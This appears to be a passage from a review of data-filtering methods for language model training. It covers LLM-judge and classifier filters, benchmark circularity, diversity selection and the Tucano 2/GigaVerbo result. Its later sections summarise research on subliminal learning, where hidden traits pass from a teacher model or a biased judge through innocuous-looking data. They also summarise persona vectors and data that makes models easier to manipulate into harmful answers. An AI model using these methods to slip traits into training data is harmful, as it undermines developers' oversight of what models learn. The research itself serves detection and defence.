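The next four rows give the evidence about the judge. A cut-off of 1 removed half the text without improving the model. A cut-off of 2 helped, and raising it to 3 removed three-quarters of the remaining text without further improvement. None of the models ran out of text in a test this short, but a full training run with the stricter cut-off would also have had to repeat the same pages more often. Gold and colleagues therefore kept everything scoring 2 or higher. They published the results as a graph without numbers, so it is hard to tell how large the gains were or whether a second run would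 reproduce them.

The last row shows that text just below the cut-off became as useful as text above it after a small language model rewrote it, which complicates the case for discarding pages. Some of that benefit may have come from the model's own knowledge, because one of the prompts told it to make something up from the keywords if a page gave too little context.

### Better at science questions, slightly worse at the rest

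The clearest comparison of judge-filtered and unfiltered web text comes from developers of a rival filter. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on a family of small models from the MiniCPM team, compares FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu and the team's own selection from FineWeb, called UltraFineWeb. The team trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens of each. These are the percentages of correct answers:

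| Test | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | UltraFineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 59.18 | 69.95 | 70.62 |
| ARC Challenge | 25.17 | 34.56 | 35.67 |
| MMLU | 28.84 | 31.80 | 32.24 |
| OpenBookQA | 22.20 | 25.20 | 26.20 |
| CommonSenseQA | 34.32 | 31.53 | 36.45 |
| HellaSwag | 42.91 | 42.17 | 42.76 |
| PIQA | 73.29 | 72.14 | 73.67 |
| SIQA | 38.95 | 38.13 | 39.61 |
| Winogrande | 55.64 | 55.56 | 55.80 |
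| Average | 42.28 | 44.56 | 45.89 |

Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of plain FineWeb raises the average test score by 2.3 points, but almost all of this gain comes from the two ARC tests of school science questions. The average gain over the other seven tests is 0.05 points. Scores rise on general knowledge (MMLU) and elementary science (OpenBookQA) but fall on all five tests of common sense and everyday situations, though some of those losses are tiny.

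This is the expected result of prompting a judge to look for school-level teaching material. The filter does give the model more of what the rubric describes, but whether that makes a better model depends on what the model is for. A developer who tested only on ARC would see a gain of 10 points, while one who tested only on CommonSenseQA would see a loss of almost 3.

### A judge against cheaper ways to choose

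Even if a judge-based filter beats no filter, one that needs less compute might do as well. In November 2025, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues compared four classifiers as the last step in cleaning English web pages (*Blu-WERP [Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline]*). For each classifier, they trained a one-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens from the pages it selected and averaged the model's accuracy over nine benchmarks.

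| What the classifier learned from | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pages similar to the benchmarks' training questions (BETR) | 53.8% |
| Two collections of questions and answers, against random pages | 51.37% |
| Pages that a Llama 3.3 70B judge scored 3 or higher | 51.28% |
| Existing datasets ranked as high, middle and low quality | 49.48% |

The judge-based filter and a fastText classifier that used no judge performed equally well. BETR (benchmark targeted ranking) performed best. It embeds every page and every benchmark training question, then treats the pages closest to any question as good examples.

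This comparison doesn't include a model trained on unfiltered data. The nearest substitute is in a separate comparison of ways to remove duplicate pages, where the model trained with the team's chosen method scored 49.22%, apparently before any classifier was applied. If the two sets of results are comparable, the judge-based filter added about 2 points, BETR added 4 or 5, and the weakest classifier added nothing. These figures are rough, since Gowtham and colleagues give BETR's result as 53.8% in one place and 53.3% in another.

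### What a classifier filter selects

Many web filters work like the fastText classifier in that comparison. They learn to tell a small trusted collection from ordinary web pages, then keep the pages that look most like the trusted ones. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in October 2025) argues that this does something other than find more text of the trusted kind, which is how developers often describe it.

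Their argument starts from what an ideal classifier would calculate. Let p_T(x) be the probability of drawing page x from the trusted collection and p_W(x) the probability of drawing it from the web. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of both, its best possible score is

s(x) = p_T(x) / (p_T(x) + p_W(x))

This score rises with the ratio p_T(x) / p_W(x), so a page scores well if it is much more common in the trusted collection than on the web. Suppose chatty explanations make up 20% of the trusted collection and 10% of the web, while worked science problems make up 5% and 0.1%. The ratios are 2 and 50, so the scores are 0.67 and 0.98. A strict cut-off favours the part of the trusted collection least like the web. Here it keeps the science problems and drops the explanations, even though explanations are four times as common in the trusted collection.

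Nait Saada and colleagues tested this with models of 350 million parameters, trained on increasingly strict selections of web text. Accuracy on ARC Easy mostly rose with stricter selection. If stricter selection also made the text more like the trusted collection, the models should have become better at predicting that collection word by word. With most trusted collections, they improved at first and then got worse. With two of them, the strictest selections led to worse predictions than unfiltered text did. The researchers then divided one trusted collection into ten parts by classifier score. Stricter filtering steadily improved predictions for the highest-scoring part and made them much worse for the lowest-scoring part, as the argument implies.

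In another experiment, they tested whether a developer with unlimited trusted text should simply train on it. They used a collection called OpenOrca to select the top 20% of a web corpus and treated this as the new trusted set, since it was large enough to train on without repetition. They then trained a second classifier to recognise that set and used it to select the top 1% of pages. The model trained directly on the trusted set reached 50.1% accuracy, and the model trained on the second selection reached 53.8%. Both sets were web text chosen with OpenOrca's help, so the experiment may mostly show that a strict filter beats a loose one. It doesn't compare filtered web pages with an equally large library of carefully edited text.

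They also propose a test of whether a filter's scores measure quality. If one dataset is cleaner than another, a model trained on the cleaner one should predict the dirtier one better than a model trained on the dirtier one does. This can happen because training is imperfect and messy text is hard to learn from. Datasets with different shares of scrambled documents mostly passed the test, but datasets sorted by classifier score failed it. Text with middling scores did better than both the lowest 30% and the top 5%. The researchers suggest that the middling text may be more varied. The test is demanding, though, because a filter can be useful even if training on the pages it keeps doesn't help a model predict the pages it removes.

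They advise using filters to remove bad text at scale, not to select a tiny "golden" subset. This advice does not fit well with their own finding that accuracy on ARC Easy mostly kept rising as the selection shrank. The ELMOD results support it better, because the benefit there stopped at a moderate cut-off.

Imitation does work when the trusted collection matches the goal. When Nait Saada and colleagues used ARC Easy itself as the trusted collection, stricter selection improved both the predictions and the accuracy. In that case, a method designed to copy the trusted collection closely also did better than the classifier. Mizrahi and colleagues built BETR, introduced in 2025, on the same idea, and its win in the Blu-WERP comparison supports that idea. So a filter can find good data if the developer can say in advance what good data looks like. The developer of a general-purpose model usually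 can't, and benchmark questions are a narrow substitute. The two groups disagree about how the best cut-off depends on a model's size and training budget. Nait Saada and colleagues found no clear trend beyond the noise, and think that Mizrahi and colleagues found one because they extrapolated.

None of these classifiers learned from a judge. The mathematical argument doesn't apply to a classifier trained on a judge's scores, because such a classifier estimates a grade rather than a ratio of probabilities, and a judge can give a high grade to a common kind of page.

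### Choosing the classifier's examples by their effect

A trusted collection, or a judge's top scores, is someone's guess about what will help a model. The MiniCPM team tests the guess before training a classifier on it. Training even a small model from scratch on 100 billion tokens takes about 1,200 GPU-hours, too many to spend on every candidate, so the team uses a shortcut:

1. It trains one model with a billion parameters almost to the end, on 1.1 trillion tokens.
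2. For each candidate set of examples, it continues training a copy of this model on 10 billion more tokens, 30% of them from the candidate and the rest from the usual mixture.
3. It compares the result with a copy that continued on the usual mixture alone.
4. It uses the candidates that helped most as good examples for a fastText classifier, with ordinary web text as bad examples.
5. It runs the same check on the text that the classifier selects, and adjusts the examples if the check fails.

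Each check takes about 110 GPU-hours. The successful candidates included textbooks, question-and-answer collections, synthetic lessons and text that a language model had scored above 4. The model-scored text has to pass the same check as the other candidates.

UltraFineWeb, the resulting dataset, beat FineWeb-Edu on all nine tests in the team's comparison. On the seven tests other than ARC, it beat plain FineWeb by an average of 1.5 points, while FineWeb-Edu gained almost nothing. The comparison doesn't show that the checking caused these gains, because the two filters also differ in the kind of classifier, the bad examples and the cut-off. A useful control would be the same fastText classifier trained on unchecked examples. The method is also biased towards data that raises scores on the tests used for checking, so a fair final comparison needs different tests.

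### The October 2026 study of instruction data

For instruction data, the most systematic recent experiment is Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*. They asked which simple measurements of a sample predict how much a model learns from it, and tried four:

- length, the number of tokens in the whole sample;
- response ratio, the number of tokens in the response divided by the number in the prompt;
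- semantic density, which is higher when the response uses rarer words;
- alignment, the similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the response.

They sorted the samples by each measurement, divided them into low, middle and high groups with about the same number of tokens, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. With two starting models (Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B) and two datasets (Natural Instructions and FLAN), this made 48 runs. They measured each model's perplexity on held-out samples, and Claude Sonnet 5 graded the model's answers to 100 held-out prompts on a scale of 1 to 10.

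Response ratio was the most reliable guide. The group with the highest ratios had clearly better perplexity, and its grades were near the top for all four combinations of model and dataset. The grades are weak evidence, though, because the groups' uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily. Alignment looked almost as good on Natural Instructions, but on FLAN the group with middling alignment scores did best.

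The researchers suspected that alignment's success was due to response ratio. On Natural Instructions, 49% of the samples with the highest response ratios were in the high-alignment group. On FLAN, 49% were in the middle-alignment group, which did best. To check, they ran 24 more experiments. When they removed the samples with high response ratios from FLAN and sorted the rest by alignment, the middle group lost its advantage. When they instead removed the samples with high alignment and sorted the rest by response ratio, the results barely changed.

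Necula and colleagues conclude that models learn more from data with plenty of answer text. The samples suggest a simple reason, which is that the groups contain very different amounts of it. In the FLAN group with the highest ratios, the median prompt has 44 tokens and the median answer 24.5. In the other two groups, the medians are 113.5 and 3. By these medians, answers make up about 36% of the tokens in the first group and under 3% in the others. In fine-tuning, a model learns mostly from predicting the answers, so with equal total tokens, the model trained on the first group had perhaps ten times as much to learn from. The measurement may reflect how much answer text a dataset contains and depend little on how good each answer is. Comparing groups with equal numbers of answer tokens would separate the two.

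The study also used only one random seed and a tenth of each dataset, and it covered only the early part of fine-tuning. It included no randomly chosen group and no judge scores, so it can't show whether a judge-based filter works. But it does provide a baseline that takes negligible compute and that a judge should have to beat.

The baseline is relevant to GigaVerbo because the 4.5 cut-off almost eliminated retrieval and summarisation tasks, which usually have long prompts and fairly short answers. The cut-off has therefore probably raised the response ratio of the remaining data a good deal. If a model trained on the stricter selection did better, the improvement might have little to do with the judge's ratings of the answers.

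### Highest scores, longest answers, random choice

In 2023, AlpaGasus made the original case for filtering instruction data with a language-model judge. It reported that a model trained on the 9,000 samples ChatGPT had scored highest beat both a model trained on all 52,000 and one trained on 9,000 random samples. The main evidence was GPT-4's judgments of the models' answers, with some human comparisons.

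A year later, Zhao and colleagues tried a much cruder rule in *Long Is More for Alignment*, selecting the 1,000 samples with the longest responses from the same Alpaca dataset. The resulting model beat one trained on the 1,000 samples with the highest AlpaGasus scores, according to GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. However, 1,000 long samples give a model more tokens to learn from than 1,000 short ones. Necula and colleagues removed part of this advantage by holding the total number of tokens constant, and answer-heavy data still did better.

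In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024), Xia and colleagues also found that hardly any of the selection methods they tested clearly beat random choice on datasets of about a million samples each. Choosing longer samples was one of the few things that helped. The methods they tested don't use an outside judge, so the result is a reason for caution about judge-based filters but doesn't show that they fail.

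These findings conflict less than they may seem to. Alpaca contains many short and careless answers, so almost any rule that removes the worst of them could help. GigaVerbo is mostly good by its judge's scores, so a filter has less to remove.

### Reading the Tucano 2 result

Corrêa and colleagues tested their Instruct models on IFEval-PT, a set of 300 IFEval prompts that they had translated into Portuguese and adapted by hand. Their 3.7-billion-parameter model scored 41.67 out of 100, and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B scored 79.33. Both models started from Qwen3-4B-Base.

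The comparison can't show whether the filter failed, even though the group had selected data for instruction adherence and the model turned out to be poor at following instructions.

Most importantly, the group did not train a model on unfiltered data. The two models differ in nearly every training step after the base model, including further pretraining on Portuguese, the instruction data and preference training. A model trained on the same GigaVerbo data without the filter might have scored 35 or 50.

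According to Corrêa and colleagues, GigaVerbo-v2 SFT also has no samples designed for IFEval-style prompts. A filter can remove bad answers, but it can't add missing prompts. A model trained on few requests for six paragraphs and a title in capitals gets little practice at meeting them, however good the answers in its training data are. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a smaller relative of the models that wrote GigaVerbo's responses, scored 63.33, which suggests that those larger models were not the main obstacle.

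Finally, the strict cut-off of 4.5 did not apply to most of the training text. General instruction following, which makes up about 80% of the mixture, had to pass only the looser cut-off of 3.5.

The model's successes are no better as evidence of the instruction filter's effect. It scored 56.22 to Qwen3-4B's 42.33 on a group of Portuguese knowledge and reasoning tests, but the extra pretraining on Portuguese alone could explain that lead.

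A proper test would take little compute. It could skip the second stage of fine-tuning on preferences, and the group's whole post-training, for six models, used only 530 kWh. Anyone could apply the 4.5 cut-off to every task in the public dataset, including the general one, then train one model on the result and another on a random sample of the same size and task mix. Testing the 3.5 cut-off would also require the samples it removed. IFEval-PT alone would be too small to detect a modest effect. With 300 prompts and scores around 40, two models would have to differ by about 8 points to make chance an unlikely explanation, though comparing them prompt by prompt would lower that threshold somewhat.

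### When a similar judge filters the data and grades the model

IFEval-PT uses software to decide whether an answer is right, which is a clear advantage over the tests in the AlpaGasus line of work. The evaluation can be circular when a language model grades a model trained on data that a similar language model chose.

Suppose both judges give an answer with bullet points half a point more than it deserves. The filter keeps too many answers with bullet points, and the trained model learns to write them. The grader then rewards the habit:

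measured gain = real gain in quality + bonus × increase in the share of answers with bullet points

Suppose the judge that filters the data and the judge that evaluates the trained model both overrate a certain kind of answer by 0.5 points. If filtering raises real quality by 0.1 points and the share of such answers from 40% to 70%, the measured gain is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25 points. More than half of that gain comes from the judges' shared bias, so the filter would seem to work even if real quality had not improved. Unlike preference leakage, this problem would remain even if people had written every sample.

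Comparing against a random sample of equal size does not help, because a model trained on the random data doesn't learn the habit and so loses for the same reason. A grader from another company helps only if its biases are different, and many judges favor Markdown and, less consistently, length. AlpaGasus used ChatGPT to choose the data and GPT-4, from the same company, for most of the grading. The win for the longest responses also depended on judges' verdicts, so a bias toward length could explain part of it. The results of Necula and colleagues are less open to this problem, since no judge chose their data. Their grading prompt also told Claude not to reward length, but a judge may not fully follow such an instruction.

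Circularity can also arise without a grader. The Llama judge in the Blu-WERP comparison was prompted to assess how useful each page would be for improving results on a list of benchmarks, which included all nine that the team then used to compare filters. BETR goes further and selects pages by their similarity to the benchmarks' training questions. Neither approach is cheating, and a developer who cares about those skills may want it. But a high score then shows that the filter improved results on the benchmarks it was designed for. To find out whether the data is better in general, the developer has to test on tasks not mentioned in the filter's rubric or examples.

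## What grading samples one at a time cannot show

A judge that grades samples one at a time gives a sample the same score whether the dataset contains one copy of it or a thousand. The score also doesn't depend on which model will train on the sample. A developer who cares about repetition, or about what a particular model will learn, has to measure these separately.

### Ten copies of one good answer

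Suppose a dataset has twenty samples. Ten of them ask for the capital of Brazil in slightly different words, and every response says Brasília. The judge rightly gives each a 5. The other ten are all different tasks, such as a translation, a summary and a short program. Each response is good but has a small mistake, so the judge gives each a 4.

A cut-off of 3.5 keeps all twenty samples, while raising it to 4.5 leaves only the ten answers about Brasília. The average score rises from 4.5 to 5, but the number of different tasks falls from eleven to one. Every score follows the rubric, so comparing the judge's scores with human labels would not reveal a problem.

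Simple software can detect this kind of repetition. For example, *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) describes a filter on stock five-word phrases that raised the share of distinct five-word sequences in a set of synthetic conversations.

Variety has to come from how the data is generated. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), a model wrote questions about German law at four levels of difficulty, and a language-model reviewer then cut the 31,777 question-answer pairs to 23,905.

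### Selecting for quality and variety together

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, combined scores with a check for repetition in a method called DEITA:

1. ChatGPT rewrites sample instructions to be more and more complex, and sample responses to be better and better. It then grades all six versions of a sample together, because it tended to give most samples similar scores when it graded them separately.
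2. Two small models learn to predict these complexity and quality scores.
3. The developer multiplies the two scores and sorts the dataset by the result.
4. Starting from the top, the developer adds a sample only if its embedding is far enough from that of every sample already chosen.

In the example above, this rule would keep one answer about Brasília, skip the other nine, and move on to the varied samples.

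The paper keeps samples whose "distance" from the nearest chosen sample is below 0.9, which makes sense only if "distance" means similarity. Argilla's *DeitaFiltering*, a public implementation, keeps samples whose distance is above 0.9 by default. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, so a sample with a similarity of 0.5 to its nearest chosen sample would pass the paper's test and fail Argilla's.

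Liu and colleagues selected 6,000 samples from 300,000 in several ways and fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on each selection. GPT-4 then graded the models' answers out of 10 on MT-Bench:

| Selection | MT-Bench |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's direct scores (from a pool of 50,000) | 5.61 |
| Random | 5.84 |
| Highest predicted quality | 6.19 |
| Highest predicted complexity | 6.27 |
| Both scores and the distance rule | 6.46 |

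The comparison doesn't include both scores without the distance rule, so it can't show how much of the last gain came from variety.

Newer results are less favourable to DEITA. Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *H-MSAE*, selected 50,000 samples from the 939,000 in Tulu 3, a public instruction dataset. Their method breaks each sample's embedding into a few dozen "concepts" and gives less and less credit for covering the same concept again. In simplified form, the value of a selection is

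Σ (total quality of the selected samples with concept f)^γ

summed over the concepts f, with γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, and one concept per task, the ten answers about Brasília are worth √50, or 7.1. The ten varied samples are worth 10 × √4, or 20, despite their lower scores. The best choice of ten is one answer about Brasília and nine varied samples, worth 20.2.

These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Effective rank is higher when the embeddings spread over more independent directions.

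| Selection | Average quality score | Effective rank | Average test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.85 | 156.1 | 57.3 |
| DEITA | 3.78 | 150.1 | 57.7 |
| MIG, an earlier method that combines quality and variety | 4.60 | 149.1 | 60.6 |
| H-MSAE | 4.99 | 158.2 | 61.6 |

H-MSAE's high average quality is unsurprising, since it selects by the same score. Without that score, it still reached 60.5, so most of its lead over random selection came from coverage and its control of sample length. The lead may be exaggerated, because the model trained on randomly selected data did unusually badly on one knowledge test. On IFEval, H-MSAE beat random selection by only 1 to 2 points across three model sizes.

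These results support pairing an adherence filter with a separate step for variety. They don't show how much variety a cut-off of 3.5 or 4.5 would remove from GigaVerbo, but a developer could measure this by comparing the dataset's embeddings before and after filtering.

### One author or several

Responses can also be too alike because one model wrote them all. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, started from about 15,000 questions with human answers. They had a Llama model answer the same questions, then made another version with answers from four different models of similar size. They fine-tuned Llama models on each version and measured how predictable the resulting models' answers were to the original Llama, using perplexity:

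| Who wrote the training answers | 8-billion model | 70-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| One Llama model | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Four models | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| People | 2.68 | 2.41 |

Training on one model's answers made the output slightly more predictable, while training on four models' answers made it less predictable. Models trained on four models' answers also predicted human text better. The differences between using one source and four are much smaller than the gap between either and human answers.

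Using more sources did not always make the models safer. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, the one trained on a single source produced the largest share of answers that were both harmful and well written. The 70-billion-parameter model produced more such answers when it was trained on several sources and the source models were large.

Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that mixing models also mixes their styles and safety training. Their single-source data always came from a Llama model and was used to train another Llama model, so the narrowing may come from the shared family rather than from having one source. GigaVerbo's responses all come from the Qwen2.5 family, which an adherence score does not show. The study is a reason to check GigaVerbo's variety, but it can't be used to estimate the loss because it did not test Qwen students, Portuguese or filtered data.

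### Traits that no sample shows

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's traits from data that seems unrelated to them. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love cats, then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
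2. Software removes every reply that is badly formatted or contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A "student" model trains on the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names cats much more often than before. An adherence judge should accept the training data, because each reply follows its prompt.

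Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random parameters. Their mathematical explanation also assumes that the teacher and student start from the same parameters. Under certain conditions, training such a student on the teacher's output moves its parameters towards the teacher's, even if the output has nothing to do with the trait.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model instead of all its parameters. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training with a medium-sized add-on, the figure was 50% with the system prompt used in training, but 13% without a system prompt. Much smaller or larger add-ons weakened the effect, and training all the parameters removed it.

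Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, dispute part of this. In October 2026 they reported transfer with all parameters trained, and between models with different starting parameters. They counted the runs in which the student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student:

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
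|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starting parameters and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer therefore does not require a shared base model, but it was much stronger with one. The experiments used small models and harmless preferences. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after the student had trained long enough to damage its general language ability.

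Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. In Pythia, this data still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo. Much of the signal in Pythia therefore came from how often each number appeared across the dataset, which no single sample can show.

These findings show that a high adherence score doesn't rule out a hidden trait, but not that GigaVerbo contains one. Qwen2.5 models wrote GigaVerbo's responses, while the 3.7-billion-parameter Instruct model started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a different base model. Tang and colleagues found transfer between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, but their student learned from the teacher's token probabilities instead of finished text.

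### When the judge has the trait

Selection can also pass on a trait that the text's author doesn't have. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had an unbiased model write several number lists for each prompt. A judge told to love a certain animal then chose among them. Fine-tuning the unbiased model on the chosen lists shifted it slightly towards that animal, and training it to prefer the chosen lists over the rejected ones had a larger effect. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a similar result for ordinary preference data, where the choice of samples can pass a trait even to a different kind of model.

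Both experiments isolated the trait by comparing a model's probabilities with and without the biasing instruction, which a normal filter doesn't do. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used the judge's full score, the probability it gave to a text, to reward a student that kept generating new text during training. They still detected transfer in 17 of 48 settings, though the effects were small. None of these experiments tested a 1-to-5 adherence score with a fixed cut-off, so the size of any such effect in a filter like GigaVerbo's is unknown.

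### Predicting what a model will learn

A developer can also examine how a sample affects the model that will train on it. *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to do this using activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The developer collects responses that show a trait, such as flattery, and responses that don't. The difference between the average activations of the two sets is the persona vector, v.

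As Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, describe it, the score for a training sample with prompt x and response y is

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where a(x, y) is the model's activation on the training response and a(x, y′) is its activation on the answer it would have written itself. Suppose a flattering response scores 2.0 along the vector. If the model's own answer scores 0.3, the difference is 1.7, and training would probably make the model more flattering. If its own answer also scores 2.0, the difference is zero, because the model already writes that way. The same sample can therefore be risky for one model and harmless for another, while its adherence score is the same for both.

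Kowal and colleagues tested this score on datasets in which half the samples had flaws such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Removing the highest-scoring samples and retraining substantially reduced the unwanted trait. Scoring 1,000 samples took 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for a standard gradient-based method. At that speed, scoring all of GigaVerbo-v2 SFT for one trait would take about 160 hours on the same hardware.

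*DataShield* (2026) applied a less compute-intensive version to harmless-looking instruction data. Models trained on the 1,000 highest-risk samples became much easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers, while models trained on the 1,000 lowest-risk samples stayed safe.

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), persona vectors flag problem samples that content filters based on language models miss. The comparison covered filters for harmful content, not adherence judges. An adherence judge should be even less likely to catch such samples, since the user may have asked for flattery. But persona vectors cover only the traits a developer thinks to test, and they require access to the model's activations.

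*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked leading language models to predict, from 100 samples of a dataset, whether training on it would increase a particular fault, such as deception. The models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Another system reached 0.80. It had a model search the whole dataset and used a statistical formula to combine the model's ratings with how common each fault usually was.

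That system's ratings also helped a classifier find harmful samples that it missed without them. When the researchers removed the flagged samples from UltraChat, a real instruction dataset, models trained on the remaining data usually chose fewer bad answers on multiple-choice tests. But in open-ended conversations, they behaved little better than models trained on all the data.
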